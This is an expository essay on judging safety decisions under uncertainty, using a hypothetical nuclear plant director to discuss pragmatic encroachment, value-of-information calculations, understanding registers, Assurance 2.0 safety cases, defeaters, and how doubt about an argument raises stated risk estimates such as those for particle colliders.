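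Fantl and McGrath (2019) argue in *Clarifying Pragmatic Encroachment* that whether someone knows something can depend on the stakes. They reason that knowing something requires being in a strong enough position to rely on it, and that whether a position is strong enough can vary with the stakes, even among positions compatible with knowledge. They claim only that the stakes make the difference in some pairs of cases, not that every rise in the stakes makes knowledge harder. Someone could avoid the conclusion by holding that knowledge requires certainty, but Fantl and McGrath, who describe themselves as reluctant converts, know of no adequate defence of that claim.

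On one version of pragmatic encroachment, a person can know something only if the gap between their evidence and certainty makes no difference to what they should do. Charity Anderson and John Hawthorne have constructed cases that are awkward for this view. In one, a passenger isn't sure that a train goes to Foxboro and ought to ask before boarding. An attendant then announces that each question will cost $500, so asking is no longer worthwhile and the passenger should simply board. The gap in the passenger's evidence no longer seems to affect what they should do, but it would be bizarre if the fee allowed them to know where the train was going.

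Fantl and McGrath reply that they now prefer a different condition, on which a person who knows something has enough warrant to use it as a reason for acting. A fee doesn't supply that warrant. They concede that other odd results remain. For instance, a passenger who loses knowledge of the train's route because of an important interview may regain it after hearing that the interview is cancelled. They add that rival theories also let knowledge return suspiciously quickly, as when a voter learns that the leaked emails incriminating a favourite politician were forgeries. McGrath's *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?* explores whether one can keep the link between knowledge and reasons for action while denying that the stakes affect whether someone knows something.

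"The stakes" can mean several things. *What's A(t) Stake?* (Baumann, 2024) distinguishes event-stakes, knowledge-stakes and action-stakes. The director needs some such distinction because the harm an overheated core could do is different from the harm that depends on her signature. If the inspector will refuse the licence anyway, the core is just as dangerous, but very little depends on whether the director signs.

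The stakes of a safety decision should affect how much understanding the director needs, but not how the company describes what she understands. Suppose the council builds a school next to the plant. She can still explain how the sensors fail as well as she could the week before, but that may no longer be enough. If the company recorded that she now understood the sensors less well, a reader would assume she had forgotten something.

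### Competence that rises with risk

Medical ethicists have had a closely related argument about how competent a patient must be to make a decision about treatment. Competence here roughly means the ability to understand the options and reason about them. In the 1980s Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock proposed that the required level should rise with the danger of what the patient chooses. A confused man might then be competent to accept a safe, life-saving injection but not to refuse it.

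Critics, including Mark Wicclair, find this asymmetry hard to accept because the man has to weigh the same facts whichever way he decides. They also suspect that doctors would use the standard to overrule choices they disliked. And a dangerous decision can be easy, so the danger alone doesn't show how much ability the decision requires. Defenders answer that a task does require more ability when it leaves no margin for error, as when someone walks a tightrope without a net.

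The worry about overruling people hardly applies to the director, because she is deciding about other people's safety and has no special right to take risks on their behalf. But the difference between how dangerous a decision is and how difficult it is matters for her too. If an inspector finds a crack across the reactor vessel, starting the plant would be extremely dangerous, and the director needs very little understanding to see that it should stay shut down. A choice between two maintenance schedules might involve much smaller harms and be far harder to get right.

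High stakes give the company reason to be surer that the director has the understanding she needs. One sensible answer in a casual conversation might be enough evidence that the manager of a small boiler has that understanding, but the company should want a stronger demonstration from the director of a reactor, even if the two decisions depend on equally simple facts.

The asymmetry is also less strange at a nuclear plant than at a patient's bedside. The director usually needs less understanding to keep the reactor shut than to start it, because nobody is at risk of an accident from a shut reactor. But if keeping it shut would leave the town without heating in January, people could die, and she needs to understand that risk too.

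### When another inquiry is worth its cost

Suppose the probability that the plant is unsafe is 0.0005, half the threshold of 0.001. Starting it has an expected value of 1 − 1,000 × 0.0005 = 0.5, so the director should start it if she has to choose today, but she may still have reason to keep asking questions if she can wait.

An inspection that revealed for certain whether the plant is safe would, with a probability of 0.9995, confirm that she can start it, and she would gain 1. Otherwise she would leave it shut and lose nothing. Her expected value with the inspection is therefore 0.9995, compared with 0.5 if she starts without it. The difference, 0.4995, is the value of the information, and equals the expected loss she would avoid, 0.0005 × 999. If doing the inspection reduces her expected value by 0.1, she should still have it done, even though starting the plant without it would be better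 than leaving it shut. If it reduces her expected value by 0.6, for example because it would delay the plant for years, she should start without it.

Perfect information is worth most when the director is closest to changing her mind:

| Probability that the plant is unsafe | Best choice without more information | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Start | 0.0999 |
| 0.0005 | Start | 0.4995 |
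| 0.001 | Either | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | Do not start | 0.99 |

In the last row, the inspection is instead valuable because it would probably show that a plant she was about to abandon is safe.

The calculation also shows why it would be odd to judge whether the director knows the plant is safe by whether her uncertainty affects what she should do. At 0.0005, her uncertainty gives her a reason to inspect if a cheap inspection is available, but without that option she should act exactly as if she were certain. By that test, she would come to know that the plant was safe just because the inspection was no longer available.

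Real inspections make mistakes. Suppose one raises an alarm at 80 per cent of unsafe plants and 1 per cent of safe ones. After an alarm, the probability that the plant is unsafe rises from 0.0005 to about 0.038, well over the threshold, so the director should not start it. After a clear result, the probability falls to about 0.0001, so she should start it. The inspection is worth about 0.39, the expected loss it prevents minus the expected benefit lost by wrongly keeping safe plants shut.

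Suppose a poorer inspection raises an alarm at 15 per cent of unsafe plants and 10 per cent of safe ones. An alarm raises the probability that the plant is unsafe only to about 0.00075, and a clear result lowers it to about 0.00047. Both are below 0.001, so the director will start the plant whatever the inspector finds. Averaged over the two results, her expected value is still 0.5. An inquiry that cannot change her choice adds nothing to its value, and if the inquiry costs anything, it leaves her worse off. It might still be worthwhile for other purposes, such as planning maintenance or designing the next plant.

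Rejecting such inquiries one at a time would be a mistake, because two independent inspections of the poorer kind have a small positive value together even though each is worthless alone. If both raise an alarm, the probability rises to about 0.0011 and the director should leave the plant shut.

The main weakness of the stopping rule is that it needs probabilities the director may not have. Jeffrey reported that many statisticians of his day thought there was often no justified way to assign probabilities to hypotheses. One of them, Abraham Wald, proposed a rule that doesn't use probabilities, which is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. Under that rule the director would never start any plant, since starting it can lose 999 and leaving it shut loses nothing. Jeffrey objected that this treats nature as an opponent who knows what people fear. He accepted that extreme caution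 is sometimes wise, but said that nobody had explained when. Even a director who has probabilities can estimate the value only of inquiries that somebody has thought of.

### Two people with the same probability

A director and an assessor can both put the probability of "unsafe" at 0.0005 and still differ greatly in what they understand. Suppose the director read the figure in a summary, while the assessor worked it out. The assessor thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that the core can heat up slowly. He puts the probability that the plant is unsafe at 1 in 25 if it can, and at about 1 in 10,000 if it can't. Together these come to roughly 0.0005.

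The assessor and the director would make the same choice, apparently for the same reason, until the new fuel supplier reports that its fuel does heat up slowly. The assessor then sees that the probability has risen to 0.04, forty times the threshold, but the director cannot tell whether the news affects her figure.

The assessor and the director would also have chosen different inquiries. The assessor can work out from his figures that finding out whether the core can heat up slowly would be worth about 0.39, which is most of the 0.4995 that perfect information would be worth. The director's single number gives her no reason to prefer that question to any other.

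A probability threshold can't also serve as a standard for understanding. A director can use the threshold to decide whether to act on her current estimate, but if she doesn't know what the estimate depends on, she can't tell when it no longer holds.

### A register of what the director does not grasp

Barrett and colleagues propose a standard that applies directly to the decision-maker. In a Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker gives a testable account of what they grasp and what they take on trust. The statement includes a "residual-incomprehension register" of the things they do not grasp. For each entry, the decision-maker answers two separate questions. The first is "Do I grasp this?", and the possible answers are not at all, its role only, partially or fully. The second is "Does my decision depend on grasping it?"

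Two entries in the plant director's register might look like this:

| Item | Does she grasp it? | Does her decision depend on grasping it? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the code-review software searches for errors | Its role only | No, only its result matters | Record the gap and take no action |
| Why the plant model leaves out slow overheating | Partially | Yes | Resolve it, defer with a warrant, or do not decide |

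Barrett and colleagues call a harmless gap in understanding "felicitous ignorance". If the decision depends on the gap, the decision-maker has a reason to consider their understanding insufficient, and there are three acceptable responses.

The director can close the gap, for example by asking the developer to explain the omission and to test the system with slow rises in temperature until she can say for herself what it would do.

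The decision-maker can defer with a warrant, which means relying on someone else's understanding for reasons she can state and defend. She has to know what part the plant model plays in the argument and why this assessor can judge it. The reason must be more specific than a good reputation, for example that he has compared similar models with data from working plants.

Or she can decline to decide until she can do one of those things.

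Barrett and colleagues tried the register in a role-playing exercise about an invented robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. The participant understood only the role of the AI model's internal architecture, but judged that the decision depended only on the model's results. Another entry concerned a target probability of 1 in 10,000, the same figure that the plant's developer claims. The participant did not understand how anyone had derived it, and marked the decision as depending on it. The exercise exposed gaps that a signature would have hidden. But for most of the gaps that mattered, the participants copied out all three responses without choosing one, and a director who did that would still have to decide how to deal with her problem.

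The exercise also suggests a fourth response, which is to change the decision. The team began by asking whether to deploy the agent and ended by asking a smaller question, whether to invest in better controls and more evidence. One participant did not know whether the company could find and recall faulty software already installed in its robots. That uncertainty mattered for deployment but not for investment. Similarly, the plant director could authorise a month of tests at very low power, where slow overheating could do no harm, and decide about full power later.

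The gap test can conflict with the stopping rule. Suppose the director can resolve the question of slow overheating, or find someone to rely on, only through an inspection that costs 0.6. Under the stopping rule she should start the plant, because the information is worth at most 0.4995. Under the gap test she has a reason not to decide. But her plant is finished and the town is cold, so not deciding has the same consequences as deciding to wait. In the exercise, one participant listed what would be lost by declining or delaying as something they did not grasp at all, even though the decision depended on it. A director who includes that loss in her register will at least not mistake delay for a neutral option.

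In the gap test, a decision has to "depend" on a gap only when some credible answer would reverse it. If every conceivable answer counted, any remaining chance that the plant is unsafe would be enough to stop the director, and the test would demand certainty. Judging which answers are credible again requires rough probabilities, so the gap test cannot replace the threshold or the stopping rule. It does let the director check whether she herself can see what her choice depends on, even when nobody can supply precise figures.

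### Judging a gap without understanding it

One objection is that the director can't know that a gap is irrelevant unless she already understands what is in it. If she doesn't understand how the code-review software works, she seems badly placed to say that her decision doesn't depend on it.

Plato's Meno raised a similar puzzle when he asked how anyone can inquire into what they do not know. Jeffrey reads part of Socrates's answer as a calculation that inquiry can be worth the effort even when success is very unlikely, if the knowledge is valuable enough. A person can therefore sensibly decide whether to look without knowing what they will find. Similarly, the director needs to know only a limit on how much difference the missing knowledge could make.

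She can sometimes get that limit from the surrounding design. For example, if the computer treats a dead sensor as if it had reported an excessive temperature, a sensor that loses power will shut the plant down, and the director doesn't need to know the many ways it might lose power. One participant in the robotics exercise reasoned similarly about the AI agent. The participant could not list everything the agent might do, but relied on an argument that the safeguards would limit the severity of harm whatever the hazard was.

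This answers the objection only in part, because the director now has to understand the limit. A sensor that sticks at a normal temperature will not shut anything down. If she thinks the design makes every sensor fault harmless, that misunderstanding will lead her to mark "no" against a gap that could destroy the plant. The answer "only its result matters" has a similar weakness, because it is safe to ignore how the code-review software works only if somebody has good grounds for trusting its results. So even an entry about harmless ignorance usually involves some unstated reliance on another person.

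Gaps can also matter in combination. Suppose the director doesn't know who calibrates either temperature sensor. She marks each gap as irrelevant because the other sensor would make up for an error. Each judgment is reasonable by itself, but the same technician may have miscalibrated both sensors.

The objection therefore defeats a register in which the director simply writes "no" against whatever she finds obscure, but not one in which every "no" has a reason, someone who understands the item has checked that reason, and she has asked what would follow if several of her answers were wrong at once. Even then, a register can list only the gaps that somebody has noticed. A director who has never heard of slow overheating will leave it out, and both of her answers about it would have been wrong.

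## When a safety argument deserves confidence

The plant director can't list a danger she has never heard of, so she relies on the assessor to tell her whether the developer's argument is good. He needs more than a general impression to judge it. Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0, a method for building and assessing safety cases, is unusually strict about how to do this. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they ask assessors to examine the reasoning and the evidence separately, and then to consider all the objections people have raised to either.

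### Reasoning without gaps

The developer supports the claim of one failure in 10,000 demands with four smaller claims, about the limits, the software, the hardware and the tests. All four could be true and the system could still fail to act, for instance if a technician switched it off for maintenance and forgot to switch it back on. The four claims therefore support the top claim only inductively.

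Bloomfield and Rushby want steps to be deductive wherever possible, which means that if the smaller claims are true, the claim above them must be true as well. The developer can achieve this by adding a side-claim, an extra claim that justifies the step. Here it would be that the four smaller claims cover everything that could stop the system from acting. The step then has the form

(side-claim and four smaller claims) → top claim

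and the developer has to find evidence for the side-claim. Anyone who looks for that evidence is likely to think of the forgotten switch, and the developer can then add a fifth claim, that the plant cannot run while the shutdown system is off.

The side-claim gives the doubt a definite place in the argument. This is the reply in Rushby (2017), *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, to the objection that anyone can make a weak argument watertight by adding "and nothing else can go wrong". Reviewers can ask how engineers searched for hazards, how diligently they did it, and how well that kind of search has worked before. On his view, an inductive step contains a doubt that nobody has identified, and anyone who knew something about it would be irresponsible not to write it down. The side-claim makes it harder for the developer to overlook the technician, although it doesn't make the plant itself safer.

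Deductive steps are also easier to review. A real safety case is too large for anyone to understand as a whole, so reviewers have to check it in pieces. They can check a deductive step on its own, but if a step has a gap, they also have to find out whether another part of the case makes up for it.

An argument is valid if each step uses exactly the claim that the step below it has established. If the hardware records show only that the sensors are reliable below 300 degrees, but the next step requires them to be reliable at any temperature, the argument is invalid. A valid argument is sound if assessors accept the justification for every step, find the evidence strong enough, and consider any open objections negligible.

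In textbook logic, a sound argument has true premises, so its conclusion must be true. Bloomfield and Rushby require only that the premises be justified well enough for people to accept them as true. A safety case can therefore be sound in their sense and still have a false conclusion, for example if a batch of sensors has a defect that nobody had grounds to suspect.

### What the evidence favours

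Logic cannot show that a test result establishes a claim, so assessors have to judge evidence differently. Bloomfield and Rushby first ask them to separate what was measured from the more useful claim they hope to draw from it. Their example is from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force asked its statisticians where to add armour to its planes. The planes that returned from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and only 1.11 in the engines, so the fuselage seemed to need the armour. The statistician Abraham Wald saw that the counts came only from planes that had survived. Planes could survive many hits to the fuselage, but those with heavy engine damage had mostly not come back. He therefore recommended putting the armour where the returning planes had fewer holes.

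The developer measured how the plant's shutdown system responded to simulated demands, but the useful claim is that the system will respond correctly to real ones.

An obvious way to judge evidence is by how probable it leaves the claim. But suppose the assessor is already 95 per cent sure that the software is correct, and the developer then runs a test that any software would pass. The assessor will still be 95 per cent sure afterwards, although the test has contributed nothing. Philosophers have therefore devised confirmation measures, which express how much evidence favours a claim over its rivals. One of them, which John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1952, is

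K = [P(E | C) − P(E | not C)] / [P(E | C) + P(E | not C)]

where C is the claim, E is the evidence, and P(E | C) is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true. K is 1 if the evidence could have occurred only if the claim were true, 0 if the evidence was equally likely either way, and negative if the evidence counts against the claim.

Suppose the claim is that the shutdown system acts when the temperature rises slowly, but the developer has only simulated fast rises. A system that handles slow rises might have a 0.98 probability of passing all the simulations, and one that doesn't might have a 0.96 probability. K is then 0.02/1.94, or about 0.01, so passing provides almost no evidence for the claim. If the developer also simulates slow rises, the probabilities might be 0.98 and 0.05, and K is then 0.93/1.03, or about 0.90.

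In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby apply the same idea to a test oracle, which decides whether a test's outcome was correct. A team argues that its oracle is sound because it performed well on the previous version of the system. A critic asks whether the requirements have changed since then, and the answer is "a little". Good performance on the old version is no evidence of how well the oracle handles the new requirements, so K is zero unless the team can say more.

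Strong evidence for a claim doesn't necessarily make the claim probable. Suppose one person in a hundred has a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 10 per cent of healthy people. For a positive result, K is (1 − 0.1)/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.82. Yet someone who tests positive has only about a 9 per cent chance of having the disease, because healthy people far outnumber those who have it. When psychologists give people problems like this, the average answer is 85 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that people are reporting the strength of the evidence instead of the probability. An assessor who accepted every claim with a high enough K could accept improbable claims, so assessors also have to consider how probable each claim is.

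A team can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss useful evidence because it looks only at the probability that the software is correct. Rushby describes a calculation in which engineers combine test results with a mathematical verification of the same software. Adding evidence that the specification is easy to test, such as an expert's opinion, hardly changes that probability, but it raises K from 0.49 to 0.76.

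The inputs to K are usually guesses. If a system that can't handle slow rises would pass the new simulations with a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.05, K drops from 0.90 to 0.53. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend that assessors try different figures to improve their informal judgement, rather than use a particular score as a rigid criterion. This seems the right way to use such a sensitive formula.

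By the same reasoning, the developer gains little by repeating the simulations of fast rises. It should look instead for a result that would be surprising if the claim were false, even given the results so far. Someone who has never used the plant model might produce such a result by analyzing the code.

### The search for defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim. The philosopher John Pollock called a defeater "rebutting" if it gives a reason to think the claim is false, and "undercutting" if it gives a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, news that the same shutdown system had failed repeatedly at another plant would rebut the developer's claim. The discovery that the plant model leaves out slow overheating only undercuts it, because the system might handle slow overheating even though nobody has tested it.

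When a reviewer attaches a defeater to a claim in Clarissa, the software that supports Assurance 2.0, the program marks that claim as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim. If the defeater turns out to be correct, the claim normally stays "unsupported" rather than becoming "false". A director looking at the diagram would therefore see that a single open objection to the plant model leaves the one-in-10,000 figure unsupported, even if hundreds of other steps are in order.

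A developer can respond to an objection to a safety argument by showing that it is mistaken, or by changing the system or the argument. Some objections remain after that, and people may knowingly accept the minor ones as residual doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend keeping a record of answered objections, which they call defeaters, so that a later reviewer with the same worry can see the response.

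The search mainly protects against confirmation bias, since the people who write a safety case are trying to show that the system is safe. It can also reveal assumptions so familiar that nobody thinks to state them, which the philosopher Slavoj Žižek calls "unknown knowns". For example, the plant's engineers might all assume that the control room will have power, and a reviewer from another industry might be the first to ask what happens if it doesn't.

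### Indefeasibility and the Tom Grabit case

Bloomfield and Rushby say reviewers should stop raising objections when the argument is indefeasible, meaning that they have considered objections so thoroughly that they are confident no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. Unlike a stopping rule based on the value of information, this one ignores cost, so the argument is unfinished as long as a credible doubt could reverse the decision, however expensive that doubt would be to resolve.

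Rushby takes the criterion from epistemology, the study of knowledge. Plato considered the idea that knowledge is justified true belief, and philosophers broadly accepted it until the twentieth century. Bertrand Russell then described someone, whom Rushby calls Alice, who looks at a clock at two o'clock and correctly believes that it is two, although the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, but she is right only by luck. Rushby comments that reviewers of a safety case would fault her for not considering the hazard of a faulty clock.

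In 1969 Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson proposed that such beliefs are not knowledge because some further truth would defeat the justification for them. If Alice learned that the clock had stopped, she would no longer have a good reason to believe it was two o'clock. But Lehrer and Paxson used an example about a stolen library book to show that a theory that counted every such truth as a defeater would be too strict.

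A teacher sees a man hide a book under his coat and leave the library. He recognises the man as Tom Grabit, who has attended his classes, and Tom did take the book. The teacher doesn't know that Tom's mother has said that Tom was thousands of miles away that day and that his identical twin, John, was in the library. If the teacher had heard only this, he would no longer have been justified in accusing Tom. But Tom's mother is a pathological liar, and John doesn't exist. Lehrer and Paxson concluded that the teacher knew all along that Tom took the book.

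They therefore added the condition that a truth defeats a person's justification only if that person was justified in believing it false. Alice had good reason to believe that the clock was working, so the fact that it had stopped still defeats her justification. The teacher had no view about what Tom's mother might have said, so her statement does not take away the teacher's knowledge.

Something similar could happen to the assessor. Suppose the sensor factory has a report on file that the plant's sensors tend to stick at normal temperatures, but its author had mixed up two part numbers and tested a different sensor. The assessor has never heard of the report and has approved the safety case. On Lehrer and Paxson's amended theory, he may well know that the sensors work. But the case fails Rushby's basic requirement that no new evidence would change the assessment. If the assessor received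 the report, he would rightly withdraw his approval until he had checked it.

Rushby is right to ask for more than Lehrer and Paxson do. Readers of their example know that Tom's mother is lying, whereas an assessor who receives an alarming report can't tell at first whether it is misleading. Since nobody could prevent every misleading report in advance, it is more reasonable to require that the safety case contain enough evidence to answer them, such as test records traceable to the installed sensors. The assessor would then spend a day checking the report, and the decision would stand.

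### Whether anyone can tell that no doubt remains

The developer and the assessor have to judge whether any credible doubt remains, but they can't examine doubts that have never occurred to them. Bloomfield and Rushby write that an argument is no longer indefeasible when there may be doubts nobody knows about. Taken literally, this standard excludes every real system. If people instead stop when they can't think of any more doubts, developers who are worse at thinking of them will finish sooner.

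In *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (2020), Rushby accepts that people can achieve only well-justified belief, not certainty. He had conceded in 2017 that all safety cases are, strictly speaking, inductive. Making the reasoning steps deductive moves the remaining uncertainty into the evidence, where people can try to assess it.

Rushby addresses the worry that people may fail to imagine some hazards by judging the search for hazards as well as its results. The side-claim that the developer has found every hazard needs evidence about the search method, how carefully people applied it, and how well it has worked in the past. He also wants several reviewers with different points of view to challenge the argument. An outsider can check whether all this happened without knowing what the search missed.

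A diligent search for hazards is good grounds for confidence when the system is of a familiar kind. If engineers have used one method at forty similar plants and later compared the hazards they found with those that turned up in operation, they have good reason to trust it at the next plant. At the first plant of a new type, they can show that they searched diligently, but not yet that such a search is enough. Any numerical bound on the chance of failure has to allow for hazards that even a good search may miss.

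Rushby thinks near-omniscient insight is possible only where both the system and its surroundings are predictable, as they are for traditional aircraft. Even there, manufacturers accept a lot of added complexity to keep the aircraft predictable. An aircraft's control surfaces have to respond differently in slow flight through warm, dense air at take-off than in fast flight through cold, thin air at cruising height. A single adaptive program could handle both, but adaptive programs are considered too unpredictable, so an aircraft may use as many as 30 separately certified sets of control rules.

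When a system can't be made predictable, Rushby suggests making a more modest claim that people can establish, for example that a simple independent monitor will detect when the main system approaches an unsafe state. He thus concedes that for some systems nobody could honestly rule out credible doubt about the original claim.

### Counting doubts and listing gaps

One could try to avoid such a difficult judgement by counting doubts. In eliminative argumentation, engineers list the reasons why a system might be unsafe and try to rule them out one by one. The idea of establishing a theory by refuting every reason to think it false goes back to Francis Bacon in 1620. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein turned it into a method for safety cases, and proposed reporting how many doubts engineers have resolved alongside the total. If they have resolved seven out of ten, they write 7|10,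 which does not mean a probability of 0.7. Confidence is meant to grow as people identify and eliminate more doubts, although the method doesn't specify by how much.

A count ignores how much each doubt matters. The three unresolved doubts might all concern cable labels, or one of them might be slow overheating. A developer could also improve the score by splitting one easy doubt into twenty trivial variants. And a diligent search can make the score look worse, since finding three more doubts turns 7|10 into 7|13 even though the reviewers now know more. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that nobody judges a hazard analysis by how many hazards it finds. A list of the remaining doubts would direct readers to them better than the notation does.

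People also disagree about whether resolving a doubt should increase confidence in a safety argument or only restore it to where it stood before anyone raised the doubt. Those who favour an increase think the work of finding and answering the doubt deserves some credit. The Kemeny–Oppenheim measure, K, suggests that either view can be right, depending on the challenge. Passing a challenge that had a real chance of exposing a fault is evidence in the system's favour. But if even a dangerous system would have passed, K is close to zero and confidence shouldn't change.

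Eliminative argumentation also depends on having a complete list of reasons for doubt. Ruling out ten reasons why a plant might be unsafe does not show that it is safe if there is an eleventh. The side-claim about hazards raised the same problem.

Richard Hawkins, Tim Kelly and colleagues use the term "assurance deficit" for any gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence in an argument. At the plant, "nobody has compared the model with a working reactor" is an assurance deficit, whereas "the model leaves out slow overheating" is a defeater. The distinction is useful because people can often see that they lack information before they can say what might be wrong.

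Hawkins and colleagues keep the main safety argument short and put the reasons for trusting it in a separate confidence argument, with marked points connecting the two. They had noticed that authors were adding claims "just in case", which made safety arguments long and rambling. Rushby thinks the separation is a mistake. He argues that the reasons for accepting a step should be in the explanation attached to that step, and that a separate argument seems necessary only to people who tolerate inductive steps.

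Rushby has a clearer standard for whether a step is good enough, but a short main argument would be easier for the director to follow. She might read only that argument, though, and never learn that nobody has compared the plant model with a working reactor. Developers could avoid this by stating the most important deficits in the main argument.

### How practitioners gain confidence

In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on safety cases or similar documents for real systems. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, aiming for a mix of industries. Nine had done this work for the car industry, six for defence, four for aviation and three for nuclear systems. They averaged 16 years' experience in assurance. One interviewer asked them all a prepared set of questions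 and followed up on their answers. Two analysts independently labelled the transcripts by topic, then revised their labels after discussing disagreements, which raised their agreement on the detailed labels from 57 to 97 per cent.

All 19 participants relied on review by colleagues or independent experts, 12 had used defeaters, and nine had used checklists. Only five described reviews that checked an argument step by step to see whether each group of claims supported the claim above it. One participant was uncomfortable with how much people trust peer review.

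The best evidence for searching for defeaters (reasons to doubt a safety argument) came from a participant whose organisation had written a safety case for every release of its product. When it first searched for them systematically, it found about 25 problems it had missed, about 12 of which were hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, but the result is striking because the company already took safety cases seriously.

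People who used defeaters complained that they did not know when to stop looking for them. Other common methods, such as going through the ways each component could fail, have criteria for when the analysis is complete. Indefeasibility doesn't fully solve the problem, because it describes the state reviewers should reach but gives them few ways to tell when they have reached it.

Only two participants had used a numerical method to assess confidence in a real system, and 13 viewed such methods negatively. Some doubted that experts could supply reliable inputs. Others didn't know how to interpret the output, such as whether a confidence of 0.82 would be enough to deploy a system. Several worried that an unreliable number is worse than none, because people outside the field may trust it.

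Fourteen participants had used the results of confidence assessments to communicate with other people, but only six had used them to support a decision to deploy a system, even though supporting such decisions is the main purpose of a safety argument.

Diemert and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is too small and informal to represent the profession. Diemert has published on his own use of eliminative argumentation, so people in his network may be more likely than most to use defeaters. Seventeen participants said that assessing confidence had helped their projects, but the study didn't examine whether the systems they had approved turned out to be safe.

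### Accepting an argument without grasping it

Suppose ten reviewers each check a tenth of the steps in the plant's safety case and correctly find nothing wrong, and a program confirms that the pieces fit together. The argument may well be sound, and the director has good reason to accept it on the reviewers' word. But perhaps neither she nor any reviewer could explain why the plant is safe. This is possible because reviewers can check deductive steps one at a time, which is why Rushby recommends using such steps.

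Rushby and Bloomfield also expect assessors to understand why a system is safe and to follow the overall argument. In *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, Rushby says that a case should help people grasp its essence, explore its details and challenge it, as well as reason correctly. But checking that each step holds doesn't show that anyone understands how the steps work together.

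Conversely, a maintenance technician who reads the developer's original four claims might notice that none of them covers the hours when the shutdown system is switched off. She can say which step fails, what the developer would have to add, and which of the other claims are unaffected. She understands the argument better than a director who accepted it on the reviewers' word, but she has less confidence in it. If the company measured understanding by confidence, it would wrongly rank the director above her.

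## How doubt about an argument changes the estimated risk

Suppose the director accepts the plant's safety case because the reviewers found nothing wrong with it. Reviewers sometimes miss flaws, and a flaw in the argument would leave the figure of one failure in 10,000 demands unsupported. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how the chance of such a flaw should change an estimate of risk. The paper is about disasters that could kill billions of people, but its formula applies to any calculated risk.

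### A stated risk of one in a billion

Let X be the event that a catastrophe occurs, and let A be the proposition that the argument in a risk report is sound. Sound here means actually free of serious flaws, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby call an argument sound when assessors have good enough reasons to accept it. The experts who write the report can estimate only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if their argument is sound. The person who has to decide needs P(X), which is

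P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A)

Suppose the report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so the reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, the catastrophe is still unlikely, say 1 in 1,000. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the stated risk. Almost all of this comes from the second term. If the experts refined their calculation until it gave one in a trillion, the total would hardly change, but halving the chance of a flaw would halve it.

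The correction is smaller when the stated risk is larger. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the argument for the plant's shutdown system is flawed, and that if it is, the system fails once in 100 demands. The chance of failure on a demand is then about 1 in 5,000, only twice the developer's figure of 1 in 10,000.

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often experts make mistakes. Journals had retracted about six in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database, but a statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff got the dose wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time, even though they know such errors can be fatal. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding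 or copying.

These figures make it hard to believe that the chance of a flaw is anywhere near one in a billion, although none of them measures how often a risk assessment is badly wrong. Most rounding errors are harmless, and a paper can be seriously mistaken without anyone retracting it. The conclusion also holds if the guesses are far off. If the chance of a flaw were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the risk would still be about a hundred times the stated risk.

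An argument can fail because of its theory, its model or its calculations. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant physics but left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Leaving slow overheating out of the model would be the same kind of error, and an assessor who only repeated the developer's arithmetic would not discover it.

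Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, doubt about an argument can make the risk more uncertain without making it higher. But when the stated risk is extremely low, they argue, doubt raises the estimate because almost any other value would be higher. They also argue that this reasoning wouldn't forbid every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but there is no known way for it to do so, and not dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous.

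The pencil example shows how much the estimated risk depends on P(X | not A). A flaw in an argument for safety is not itself a danger, so P(X | not A) has to be the risk people would estimate without that argument. The plant's director could estimate it from the failure records of other shutdown systems, but an experiment that nobody has tried has no such records.

### Two particle colliders

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, some people feared that it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe and have not destroyed the stars. In 1999 one group used this reasoning to calculate that the risk was below two in a billion per year of operation. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had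 a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the limit they calculated.

The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument that it was safe. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because if such an event had destroyed the planet, nobody would be left to observe it. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The episode shows that experts can miss a flaw even when the stakes are enormous. But the repaired argument supported an even lower figure than the flawed one, so the flawed argument's conclusion seems to have been true.

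The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider at CERN was that it might create a black hole that consumed the Earth. Ord and colleagues asked what people would have to believe to accept the experiment if they would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the total risk would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it overly bold to assume a figure that low without an argument for it, though they stressed that the numbers were illustrative.

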